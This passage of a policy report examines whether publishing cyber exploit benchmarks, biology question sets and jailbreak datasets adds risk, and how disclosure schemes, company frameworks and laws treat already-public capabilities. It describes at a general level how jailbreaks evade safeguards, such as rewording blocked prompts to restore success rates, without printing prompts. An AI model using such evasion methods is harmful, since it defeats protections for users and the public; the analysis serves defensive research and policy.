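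Researchers would also need to detect attacks equally well before and after the release, for instance by searching stored network traffic as Pauley and colleagues did. Their attack counts should start before GLM-5.2 came out in June and include attacks made without AI. If GLM-5.3's share of attacks grew while the total number followed its earlier trend, attackers had probably just switched models. If the total rose above that trend soon after the release, and attacks with other models did not fall, the release probably added attacks.

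To measure the harm from attacks, researchers would need to know how many succeeded and how much they harmed the victims. A count of attacks is not enough, because automated agents can easily make thousands of attempts that fail. To measure the benefit to defenders, researchers would need to know how many flaws people fixed because GLM-5.3 found them, and how many of those people could not have used a closed model. Z.ai's figure of 2,400 flaws covers all its GLM models and does not provide either number.

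Helplines and police could record whether a reported image was AI-generated and, if they can tell, which model made it. Comparing those reports before and after the release of Flux would show much more about harm than download counts do.

Lambert's dispute with his critics will be hard to settle even with good data, because neither side said in advance what would count as "fine" or as a disaster. Before the next open model of this kind comes out, both sides could write down how large a rise in successful attacks or losses they expect within six months, and how much of it they would attribute to the model.

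## Publishing dangerous capability evaluations

Companies and governments base release decisions partly on dangerous capability evaluations, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it is often hard to judge whether these tests are valid. Outsiders can judge a test much better if they can see it, but its tasks and solutions could also teach the skills it measures. Evaluators who publish often reply that they built the test from security flaws or papers that were already public.

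### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluator can release some parts of a test and hold back others. The table includes elicitation methods, which are ways of drawing out a model's best performance.

| Part | What a misuser gains | What outside evaluators and defenders gain | Does a public source settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A list of the problems experts think matter | They can see what the test measures and try it on other models | Not entirely, because the selection is new |
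| Answers | Checked solutions without the work of finding them | They can spot mistakes and calculate scores themselves | Only if the same answers are public too |
| Task environments with automatic graders | Somewhere to practise, or to train a model | They can repeat the test without relying on the developer | No, because somebody had to build and check them |
| Elicitation methods | Better results from a model they already have | They can tell a weak model from a badly run test | Mostly, if ordinary tools work as well |
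| Scores | Help in choosing a model | Warning of what attackers may soon be able to do | Mostly, if anyone can run the test on the model |

The answer to an evaluation question can be worth much more than the question. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 public flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gave models the fix for each one. Yet Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who can exploit any one of them in a deployed version of V8, so a working exploit is clearly worth much more than the public record of the flaw.

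Mythos Preview wrote full exploits for 18 of the 41 flaws. It made three attempts at each flaw, at an average of $204 per attempt, or about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. Publishing those exploits would save that much for someone who already had Mythos. It would help everyone else far more, because the eight publicly available models in the study wrote only one full exploit between them. Lee and Brumley published their code, the task environments and the public models' transcripts. Leaving out Mythos's transcripts, whatever the reason, kept nearly all the working exploits out of the release.

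Answers can also contain non-public information that the questions do not. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce known software flaws, and the agents incidentally found 10 zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in the same software. An evaluator who posted every answer without reading it would have published those too.

The "already public" argument is stronger for elicitation methods. In a second round, Lee and Brumley sent the models short reminders during each attempt, such as to keep going or submit what they had. This raised the number of flaws through which GPT-5.5 gained at least limited control of the engine's memory from 13 to 22. OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, which anyone can use, raised it to 20 at a fifth of the original cost, so publishing the reminders gave very little help to people who would misuse GPT-5.5. The details are more useful to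 evaluators, because the same reminders cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's total from 16 to 8, and someone who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate that model.

### Why a test built from public material can be new

CyberGym consists of 1,507 flaws from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically searches open-source programs for flaws. A model receives a description of a flaw and the program's code, and has to write a proof of concept. To build the test, the researchers searched each project's history for the change that fixed the flaw and had a language model turn the programmers' notes into clear descriptions. They removed vague or duplicate cases and reran the known proofs of concept to make sure they still worked. The grader runs a model's answer on the program's versions from before and after the fix, and accepts it if only the old version crashes.

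None of this work required secret information, but someone starting from the raw records would have to repeat it. The fairest baseline is slightly more than the raw records, because an earlier public collection, ARVO, had already packaged the software for 1,368 of the flaws so that others could run it. CyberGym mainly added the selection, descriptions and scoring.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a harder test with 898 tasks, took many of its flaws from CyberGym. CyberGym's programs stop at the first memory error, which prevents an attacker from going further, so the researchers rebuilt them without that check. Some other flaws had no public input that triggered them, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the inputs and then checked them by hand. Google keeps the inputs that trigger many Chrome flaws private, but the researchers recovered usable ones from the tests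 that programmers had published with the fixes. These parts of ExploitGym were new, even though all of its sources were public.

Other parts of ExploitGym contained less than what was already public. Full exploits for some Linux kernel flaws were already online, and the ExploitGym researchers reduced them to inputs that only trigger the flaw. An evaluator therefore has to compare each part of a test with its own source. The evaluator should also expect baseline drift, since CyberGym required only crashes but was then used to build a test that requires complete attacks.

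Wang and colleagues argue that ExploitGym poses no immediate risk because the software's makers had patched every flaw before the test included it. Patching gives less protection than this suggests, because 193 of the tasks concern the Linux kernel, which organisations in the Cyentia Institute's data were very slow to patch. A model could also learn general exploitation skills by practising on flaws that have already been patched.

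### Graders as training signals

A program that can check thousands of answers automatically can also reward a model during training. Lee and Brumley observe that developers increasingly use benchmarks this way, and they designed ExploitBench so that the same setup would work for testing and training. Its grader gives partial credit for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control, which makes ExploitBench both a more informative test and a better training tool. In the main test, none of the eight public models took full control. A grader that rewarded only complete exploits would have given them nothing to learn from, but this one would have rewarded Claude Opus 4.7, for example, for gaining limited control of memory through 12 of the flaws.

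There is good evidence that training on such tasks works. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes software that turns public hacking puzzles into practice environments within minutes. Models trained on just 486 recorded attempts beat strong competitors by up to 9.9% on three benchmarks. *CyberFactory* (2026) similarly used public records of real flaws, and its model, OpenAegis, scored 28.5 points higher than the Qwen 3.5 model it started from and 14.8 points higher than GLM-5.2. Part of that gain came from training on the successful attempts of another model, which had extra guidance.

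Both teams built their own tasks, however, so their results are weak evidence of what one more published benchmark would add. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that was also trained to reproduce real flaws. Its developers wrote their own grader because they considered CyberGym's method unreliable. Withholding CyberGym would probably not have stopped any of these teams, but others do train on it directly. *Mastermind* (2026) used 260 CyberGym tasks for training and another 200 to measure the result.

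The people who gain most from a public grader can train a model but lack the time or expertise to build reliable tasks. That group will probably shrink as software for building tasks improves, which would weaken the case for withholding cyber tasks. Some people who train on these tasks are defenders. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a follow-up with 920 public tasks, tests models on finding, triggering and repairing flaws, so training on it could produce better repair tools.

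In biology, however, a program can't check a laboratory procedure by running it, so an expert has to supply the correct answer. This makes the answers scarcer and more expensive than the questions.

### What evaluators chose to release

In the best-documented case involving biology questions, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. They argued that private tests kept outside researchers from studying how to make models safer. In particular, they wanted a public way to measure "unlearning", or training a model to lose hazardous knowledge.

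To limit the danger, they chose questions about knowledge that is close to the most hazardous material, or that comes before it in making a weapon. They excluded any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set under US export controls. The team also consulted biosecurity experts about which topics to cover, a useful precaution because a set of harmless questions can still show a reader what to study.

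The screening removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. Models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so leaving out the sensitive material barely affected the measurement. The similarity might also help a misuser, if training a model on the public questions raised its scores on the private ones.

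The public release helped safety research. Unlearning cut one small model's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, and barely changed its general knowledge. But further training restored the cyber knowledge that unlearning had removed, so the method would not protect open weights. GPT-4 could already answer 82% of the biology questions. Publishing the answer key was probably reasonable, because it added little to what a strong model of the time could provide.

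The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) is harder to obtain because its developers restrict access. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the July 2026 version as 279 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, developed and reviewed by virologists, with explicitly hazardous material excluded. Li and colleagues considered similar screening sufficient for publication. The test's developers are probably more cautious because troubleshooting depends on tacit knowledge. Expert-checked answers could help novices recognise bad advice, which those in Hong and colleagues' trial struggled to do. Even if every experiment in the test came from a published paper, the explanation of what went wrong might be new.

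Restricting access to the test makes its results harder to interpret. The developers of Beam, an AI model, tested it on only the 107 questions without images and concluded that it was among the highest-performing models. Readers who can't see the test can't tell whether those 107 questions are easier than the rest.

Researchers publish cyber tests mostly for practical reasons. CyberGym-E2E released its data and software so that others could reproduce the results. Developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM models have all reported scores on the original CyberGym, which lets outsiders compare American and Chinese models on the same tasks. Lee and Brumley say defenders can use ExploitBench's scale to decide what to fix first, since a flaw that a model can turn into full control is more urgent than one it can only use to crash a program. They also say that all the flaws they tested had patches and that,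 as far as they could tell, the models found no zero-days.

Government institutes use both public and private tests. When UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, they ran the public ExploitBench and AISI's private simulated company network. They disclosed that the network has about 20 machines and that, on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of 32, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. They also listed ways it is easier than a real target, such as having no active defenders. They give no reason in their report for keeping the network itself private. One good reason would be that, if it were published, a developer could train a model on the route through it, and the institutes would then have to build another.

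### The costs of secrecy and of leakage

If an evaluation is secret, outsiders can't find its mistakes, which could go unnoticed for years. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) shows that CyberGym's grader can accept an input that triggers a different flaw from the intended one, although CyberGym's researchers wrote that a successful answer "accurately reproduces the specific vulnerability" in question. This kind of error could have inflated the results of ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 broke into the target in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them. A grader that checked only for a break-in would have reported 75% more successes. The other 90 break-ins are still worrying, but they don't show that the model can exploit the intended flaw.

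Selective reporting is another danger. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. AI developers face a similar temptation when they design, run and interpret their own secret tests. The stakes are highest for open weights because their release can't be undone.

Publishing an evaluation makes high scores on it harder to trust. The best models solved about a fifth of CyberGym's tasks in 2025, and Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 a year later. The increase could come from better general ability, practice on similar tasks or having seen the answers, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. The increase is not evidence that Z.ai trained on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 also beat earlier open models in Irregular's tests, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of its ability.

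Good test design can reduce the effect of leakage. ExploitBench's grader rearranges the engine's memory each time it runs an exploit, so an address copied from an old write-up will be wrong. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such fixed addresses, and none earned credit. Multiple-choice questions have no comparable protection, because a model that has memorised the right letter can score the same as one that understands the subject.

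### Between publishing and withholding

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends asking whether a release only documents a weakness or "materially reduces the effort, expertise, or resources" needed to exploit it. This is a better question than whether the sources are public, and it often leads to releasing only part of a test.

The reporting standard STREAM shows how much a developer can disclose without publishing the test. It lists 28 details that a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should give, including the number of questions, how graders scored them, which safeguards were active and how human experts performed. Developers should also include a sample question and answer, with dangerous details redacted if necessary, and state how typical the sample is. If a detail is too hazardous to print, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a national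 AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already give such institutes many details, so this would often require little extra sharing.

For full marks under STREAM, a developer must also say which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. METR found this kind of detail missing from OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. An outside body's statement is also useful only if that body is free to disagree.

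Evaluators can also publish a random sample of the questions and keep the rest private to help detect leakage. If a model answers 80 of 100 public questions correctly but only 60 of 100 private ones, it has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones, because a random split would produce a gap that large by chance only about once in 500 trials. Li and colleagues' 122 private questions are less suitable for this test because experts removed them for being sensitive, so they may differ from the others in difficulty.

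Test developers can let outsiders examine the whole test by giving access only to vetted researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that give approved security researchers models with fewer safeguards, and the ExploitGym researchers used both programmes. Test developers could share questions and answers on similar terms. The main drawback is that an approved researcher can leak the material, which becomes more likely as more people are approved.

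Delaying publication can make some material less dangerous. The ExploitGym researchers promise to withhold anything they produce about a new flaw until a patch exists or 90 days have passed, which gives the software's maker time to fix it. Waiting 90 days would reduce the danger of a hazardous virology answer much less, because nobody would be working on a fix in the meantime.

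## Publishing jailbreak datasets

Delaying publication makes more sense for a jailbreak than for an answer to a virology question, because the operator of a closed model can use the time to build a defence. But researchers have published very large collections of jailbreaks, often arguing that the prompts, or the methods behind them, were already public.

### What the datasets contain

*SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, introduces JailbreakDB, which merges 445,752 prompts from 48 sources. Some are plain harmful requests with no trick for getting past a refusal, so the number of working jailbreaks is smaller. JailbreakDB also has more than a million harmless prompts, which developers can use to check whether a filter blocks ordinary users.

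Developers use jailbreak datasets to train and test safeguards, and academics use them to compare defences. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 18 automated attack methods on 33 models and defences and found that no attack or defence worked in every case. It also used automated attacks to train a model to refuse more reliably. People who want to misuse models want jailbreaks too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Those reports are evidence of demand for jailbreaks, but they don't show that the group uses researchers' datasets.

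The "already public" argument is strongest for prompts that researchers copy from public forums. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, including Reddit and prompt-sharing websites. Some were only partly public, since 469 came from six Discord servers that people can join only through an invitation link. The paper also identified five prompts that succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Someone picking prompts at random would find one of those five about once in 281 tries, so a dataset that marks the best prompts offers more than the unsorted posts. But one of the websites, JailbreakChat, already ranked its prompts by users' votes, which gave misusers a rough guide before the study came out.

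The argument is weaker for prompts that researchers produce themselves. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for comparing attacks, defends its release partly by arguing that the code for most attack methods is open source, so malicious users can already generate such prompts. But few of them may do so in practice. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) focused on handwritten jailbreaks because automatically optimised ones are costly, require substantial expertise and are less common. A finished prompt, like a finished exploit, can be used without that expense or expertise.

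Records of harmful answers need a different defence. *JailbreakBench* argues that search engines provide most of the information its prompts ask for. That is reasonable for simple factual requests, but Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included requests that a person could hardly fulfil with a search engine, such as comparing several supplied documents and recommending one approach. Publishing such a request reveals little, but publishing a good answer may reveal information that isn't available anywhere else. JailbreakDB comes with 166,200 records of models' outputs. Some are presumably refusals, so the danger depends on how many are competent answers to hard requests.

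### From open release to controlled access

Shen and colleagues acknowledged that their study might help people misuse AI models, but thought it more important to raise awareness so that developers would build stronger safeguards. *JailbreakBench* showed its prompts to leading AI companies before publishing them, and expected developers to train models on them. Piet and colleagues wrote that the benefits of their dataset significantly outweighed the risks of documenting techniques that were "already publicly known". Their case is fairly strong, because the prompts dated from 2023, more than a year before the dataset came out.

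Some newer projects restrict access even to material from existing collections. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) combines prompts from four benchmarks. The paper describes a plan to give the benchmarks' maintainers 14 days to review the release, then offer the prompts on request to researchers doing defensive work. This notice lets the maintainers object to the reuse of their material, but it gives AI developers no time to prepare a defence.

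The benchmarking consortium MLCommons took every attack in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* from published papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions, yet withheld the prompts, templates and code. *JailbreakBench* made the opposite decision based on much the same fact, that the methods were already public. MLCommons withheld the material partly because ready-made versions make misuse easier. It also worried that developers would train on the published prompts and score better without making their models safer. That second reason would justify withholding the prompts even if they didn't help misusers.

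Nobody can withdraw results once they are published, so MLCommons judged each item by the worst realistic harm it might cause instead of the typical harm. It offers the evidence it withheld to authorised auditors and researchers, but the only outside check it has described so far is one member organisation's review of the attacks. More checking would be useful because the benchmark's automated judge still makes more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable.

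### How long published jailbreaks keep working

The oldest of Shen and colleagues' five most effective jailbreak prompts had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked for all that time, because a prompt can stay on a website long after a developer has blocked it. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts in the study succeeded less than 10% of the time.

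However, the update was easy to get around. The most effective prompts still succeeded 48% of the time. Changing 5% of their words raised this to 78%, and changing 10% raised it to 86%. A dataset of blocked prompts can therefore still give good starting points to someone who wants to misuse a model.

Separate detectors also become less effective as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues trained one on the first month of their data and tested it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000, retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts cut the share missed from 4% to 0.3%, without any new labelling by people. But Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers wouldn't adapt to the detector, and real attackers probably would.

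The weekly retraining also suggests that academics and small companies depend more on public datasets than companies with popular chatbots do. A company that runs a popular chatbot can learn about new jailbreaks from its users' prompts. Academics can't see those prompts, and a small company may have too few of them.

Jailbreaks often carry over from one model to another. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* warned the public about two that affected several AI services. MLCommons tested known techniques on eight open-weight models and found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average. Most of the increase came from the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, where it averaged about 21 percentage points, so the average change for the other five must have been close to zero. Three of those five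 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they detected the jailbreak and refused. With so few models and an imperfect judge, the evidence for a difference between small and large models is tentative.

Public techniques can still defeat some of the strongest models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of harmful request) for two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Although the techniques were public, someone still had to find combinations that worked.

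### Repairing closed models and open weights

A closed model's operator can protect every user at once, without waiting for people to install a software patch. Eighteen days after the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocked the reported technique. Many software vendors take longer to fix a flaw, but Anthropic was under unusual pressure because it had switched the model off. Unlike most software patches, a classifier can mistake harmless requests for harmful ones, and this one blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests than were blocked before.

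Other developers have responded less promptly or not at all. Shen and colleagues notified five organisations, and only one had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Some companies doubt that reports of individual jailbreaks can lead to a lasting fix. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, quotes Google's explanation that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a developer can block the attacks it knows about without preventing every future one.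 A short delay before publication is useful even if it only gives the developer time to block those known attacks.

For open weights, a delay protects only people who use the model through a service, because the service can add a filter. Developers could try to build stronger defences into the weights before release, but these aren't reliable yet. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers there built TamperBench, a tool that simulates attacks on open-weight models, and concluded that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a released model will stay safe.

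### Whether misusers need the datasets

Someone who can download a model with its safeguards removed doesn't need a jailbreak for that model. In MLCommons' tests, known jailbreak techniques worked best on the smaller open models, which are also the easiest to run and retrain at home. Publishing more prompts that jailbreak those models probably adds little harm.

Jailbreaks for the best closed models can unlock abilities that no open model has yet. Such a jailbreak is most valuable until the operator blocks it or an open model catches up. If the operator takes 18 days to block the jailbreak and open models are four to seven months behind, a researcher who publishes immediately gives misusers 18 days of access to abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Publishing after the fix gives them much less, unless a slight rewording makes the jailbreak work again. By the same reasoning, a collection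 of prompts that worked on GPT-4 in 2023 offers very little that an unrestricted open model doesn't.

Skilled misusers may not need a dataset for closed models either. Xander Davies of AISI said that within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5, his team had a jailbreak that extracted malicious answers to single questions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But his team members are specialists, and their jailbreak was not yet universal. Someone with less skill could gain more from a published prompt, especially if they already use a chatbot and wouldn't bother to set up another model.

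Anthropic illustrates its draft severity scale with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and its severity drops to zero, however easy the jailbreak is to find.

If a jailbreak gives attackers something new, it rates worse on the scale when the technique is public. Prior publication may still mean that another copy adds little harm. But to argue that the jailbreaks themselves are fairly harmless, anyone publishing a dataset would have to show that people can get the same help elsewhere.

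### Whom to tell and when to publish

Unlike most researchers who find software flaws, those who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. Only three of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaking accepted it as a valid report.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes three remedies that Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that year: a standard report form, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass reports to every affected developer and track the repairs. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that puts part of the plan into practice. The person reporting a flaw fills in one form, with as few as six required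 answers, and chooses which developers, agencies and databases should receive it.

Bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws, are the main alternative. Their publication rules differ a lot from those researchers have proposed.

| Scheme | Who gets the report | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | The developer running the bounty | Nothing without its consent, even after a repair |
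| Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anthropic, and other affected developers if the finder wishes | The findings, once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | All affected developers and relevant government bodies at once | A general account, after a repair or a limited waiting period |
| FLARE-AI | Whichever recipients the finder selects | The finder decides |

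Permanent secrecy under the bounties keeps dangerous prompts away from people who would misuse them, but it also hides how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. It may even stop someone who finds a jailbreak from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers private, and let researchers describe their work in general terms. They also want the clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. Those figures would help people judge a developer's safeguards without giving them a working jailbreak.

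FLARE-AI is still far from being such a clearinghouse. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described FLARE-AI at its July launch as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One planned route sends reports to CERT/CC, whose specialists, according to Carnegie Mellon University, will review each one and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports.

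Even basic information about prior publication is often missing. Organisations that receive flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know, to decide what to fix first, whether a flaw is public or soon will be. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question. A jailbreak already spreading on social media needs an immediate fix, and keeping the report confidential for weeks would mostly leave other developers uninformed.

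None of these schemes works well for open weights, because downloaded copies will be as vulnerable when the waiting period ends as they were when it began. The wait would still give hosting companies time to add filters and the developer time to train a more resistant version for people willing to switch.

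## Company policies and laws that count what is already public

Some company policies and laws treat prior availability as a reason to require less of a developer. They differ in what must already be available (a piece of information, a tool or an equivalent model), who must show that it is, and whether making something easier to use counts as adding to what is already public.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

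OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, a clause on marginal risk lets it lower its own requirements for that type of danger. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

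Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework and rated its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival barely constrains it if the rival has published weights. Users can remove the safeguards from published weights, so almost any safeguard on a closed service would be more protective. The main protection is then the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

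OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, to decide whether a model helps novices enough to rate as High in biology. It also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce the same outcome at that scale, for that cost or by that attacker. A model that makes a known attack much easier or cheaper can therefore create a net new danger. A rival's release can't move OpenAI's model below High, but it can lead OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires for that model.

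OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, places models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines in its lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons. But the tier's examples include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step procedures, which a novice may find hard to get from a search engine. The tier also covers minor help to experts, which may explain these examples.

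### Anthropic's marginal risk analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set an absolute limit by committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic would have paused if it could not put those measures in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

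Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic relies on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects from continuing. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the decision.

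Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This makes it harder to use a small added risk to obscure a large total risk. But Anthropic does the analysis itself. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from its public version.

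Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its present protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do. Its commitment to delay a model that can automate AI research depends more on competitors. If Anthropic is ahead, the commitment applies only when there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic therefore has no obligation to wait when the evidence about rivals is unclear, although it may still choose to. The condition also treats a model that rivals are expected to build soon much like one that already exists.

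### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, has a looser condition. The company wrote that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", and that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. A rival's failure to do so could therefore be enough for DeepMind to reduce its safeguards, even if the rival released nothing. Unlike OpenAI, DeepMind did not list tests it would have to meet first.

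Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defines danger partly by what is already available. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk. Read literally, this could exempt a second model just as dangerous as one already public, because neither would uniquely enable the scenario. A lower risk category limits the effect of this exemption, since Meta also said it would not release a model that provided significant uplift towards such a scenario.

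Outsiders have had little opportunity to check how Meta applies these definitions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

### Public information in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model".

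The last phrase prevents one kind of baseline drift, because a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot that already gives the same answer. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack by itself.

The exclusion is less clear about a model that assembles scattered facts. A weapons plan drawn from a dozen papers may contain nothing new, but a developer would have trouble arguing that the papers present it in a "substantially similar form." SB 53 doesn't define that phrase. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made the test whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. That wording dealt more directly with ease of access.

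Developers initially decide what the exclusion covers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not ban release, so a developer who applies the exclusion too broadly would leave risks out of its published assessments.

### Published weights under US export rules

US export rules generally don't cover unclassified software or technology that someone has "published", meaning "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting weights for anyone to download normally meets this definition, so the developer doesn't have to show that an equivalent was already public or that the weights are safe.

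Because of the exemption, a company may need a licence to send weights privately to one foreign customer but generally doesn't need one to publish them to the whole world. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were closed models when the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026. If Anthropic had published their weights, the exemption would probably have excluded them from those rules.

An exception for guns shows that export rules can take ease of use into account. Files for making a firearm that are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool remain export-controlled even after someone posts them online. An ordinary technical description of the same part can qualify as published. Regulators could likewise treat AI weights, which people can run, differently from a paper that explains how to train them.

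In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The exemption made sense because guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. But each more powerful open release would have raised the level at which controls began, however dangerous that release was. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

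### Safe reference models in the EU

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer can do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

The reference must be a model that was on the market before the code came out, or one that passed the code's full risk assessment. The developer must know enough about the reference to make the comparison, and must have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model can't score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, or differ in ways likely to increase the risk, including in how people can get and use it. A developer therefore can't assume that a model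 with open weights is as safe as an equally capable one behind a monitored service.

The EU code relaxes testing when a comparable model is acceptably safe, whereas OpenAI's clause lets the company relax its safeguards when a comparable model is poorly protected. The code's weak point is that older models can serve as references without having passed the full assessment.

The code's security requirements use a different test, exempting a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one whose weights anyone can download. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, so the exemption can expand with each open release, as the one in the abandoned US rule could.

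| Rule | What must already exist | Who judges it | Does ease of use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | A rival's High or Critical model with weaker safeguards | OpenAI, which must announce any change | Only as part of the overall risk |
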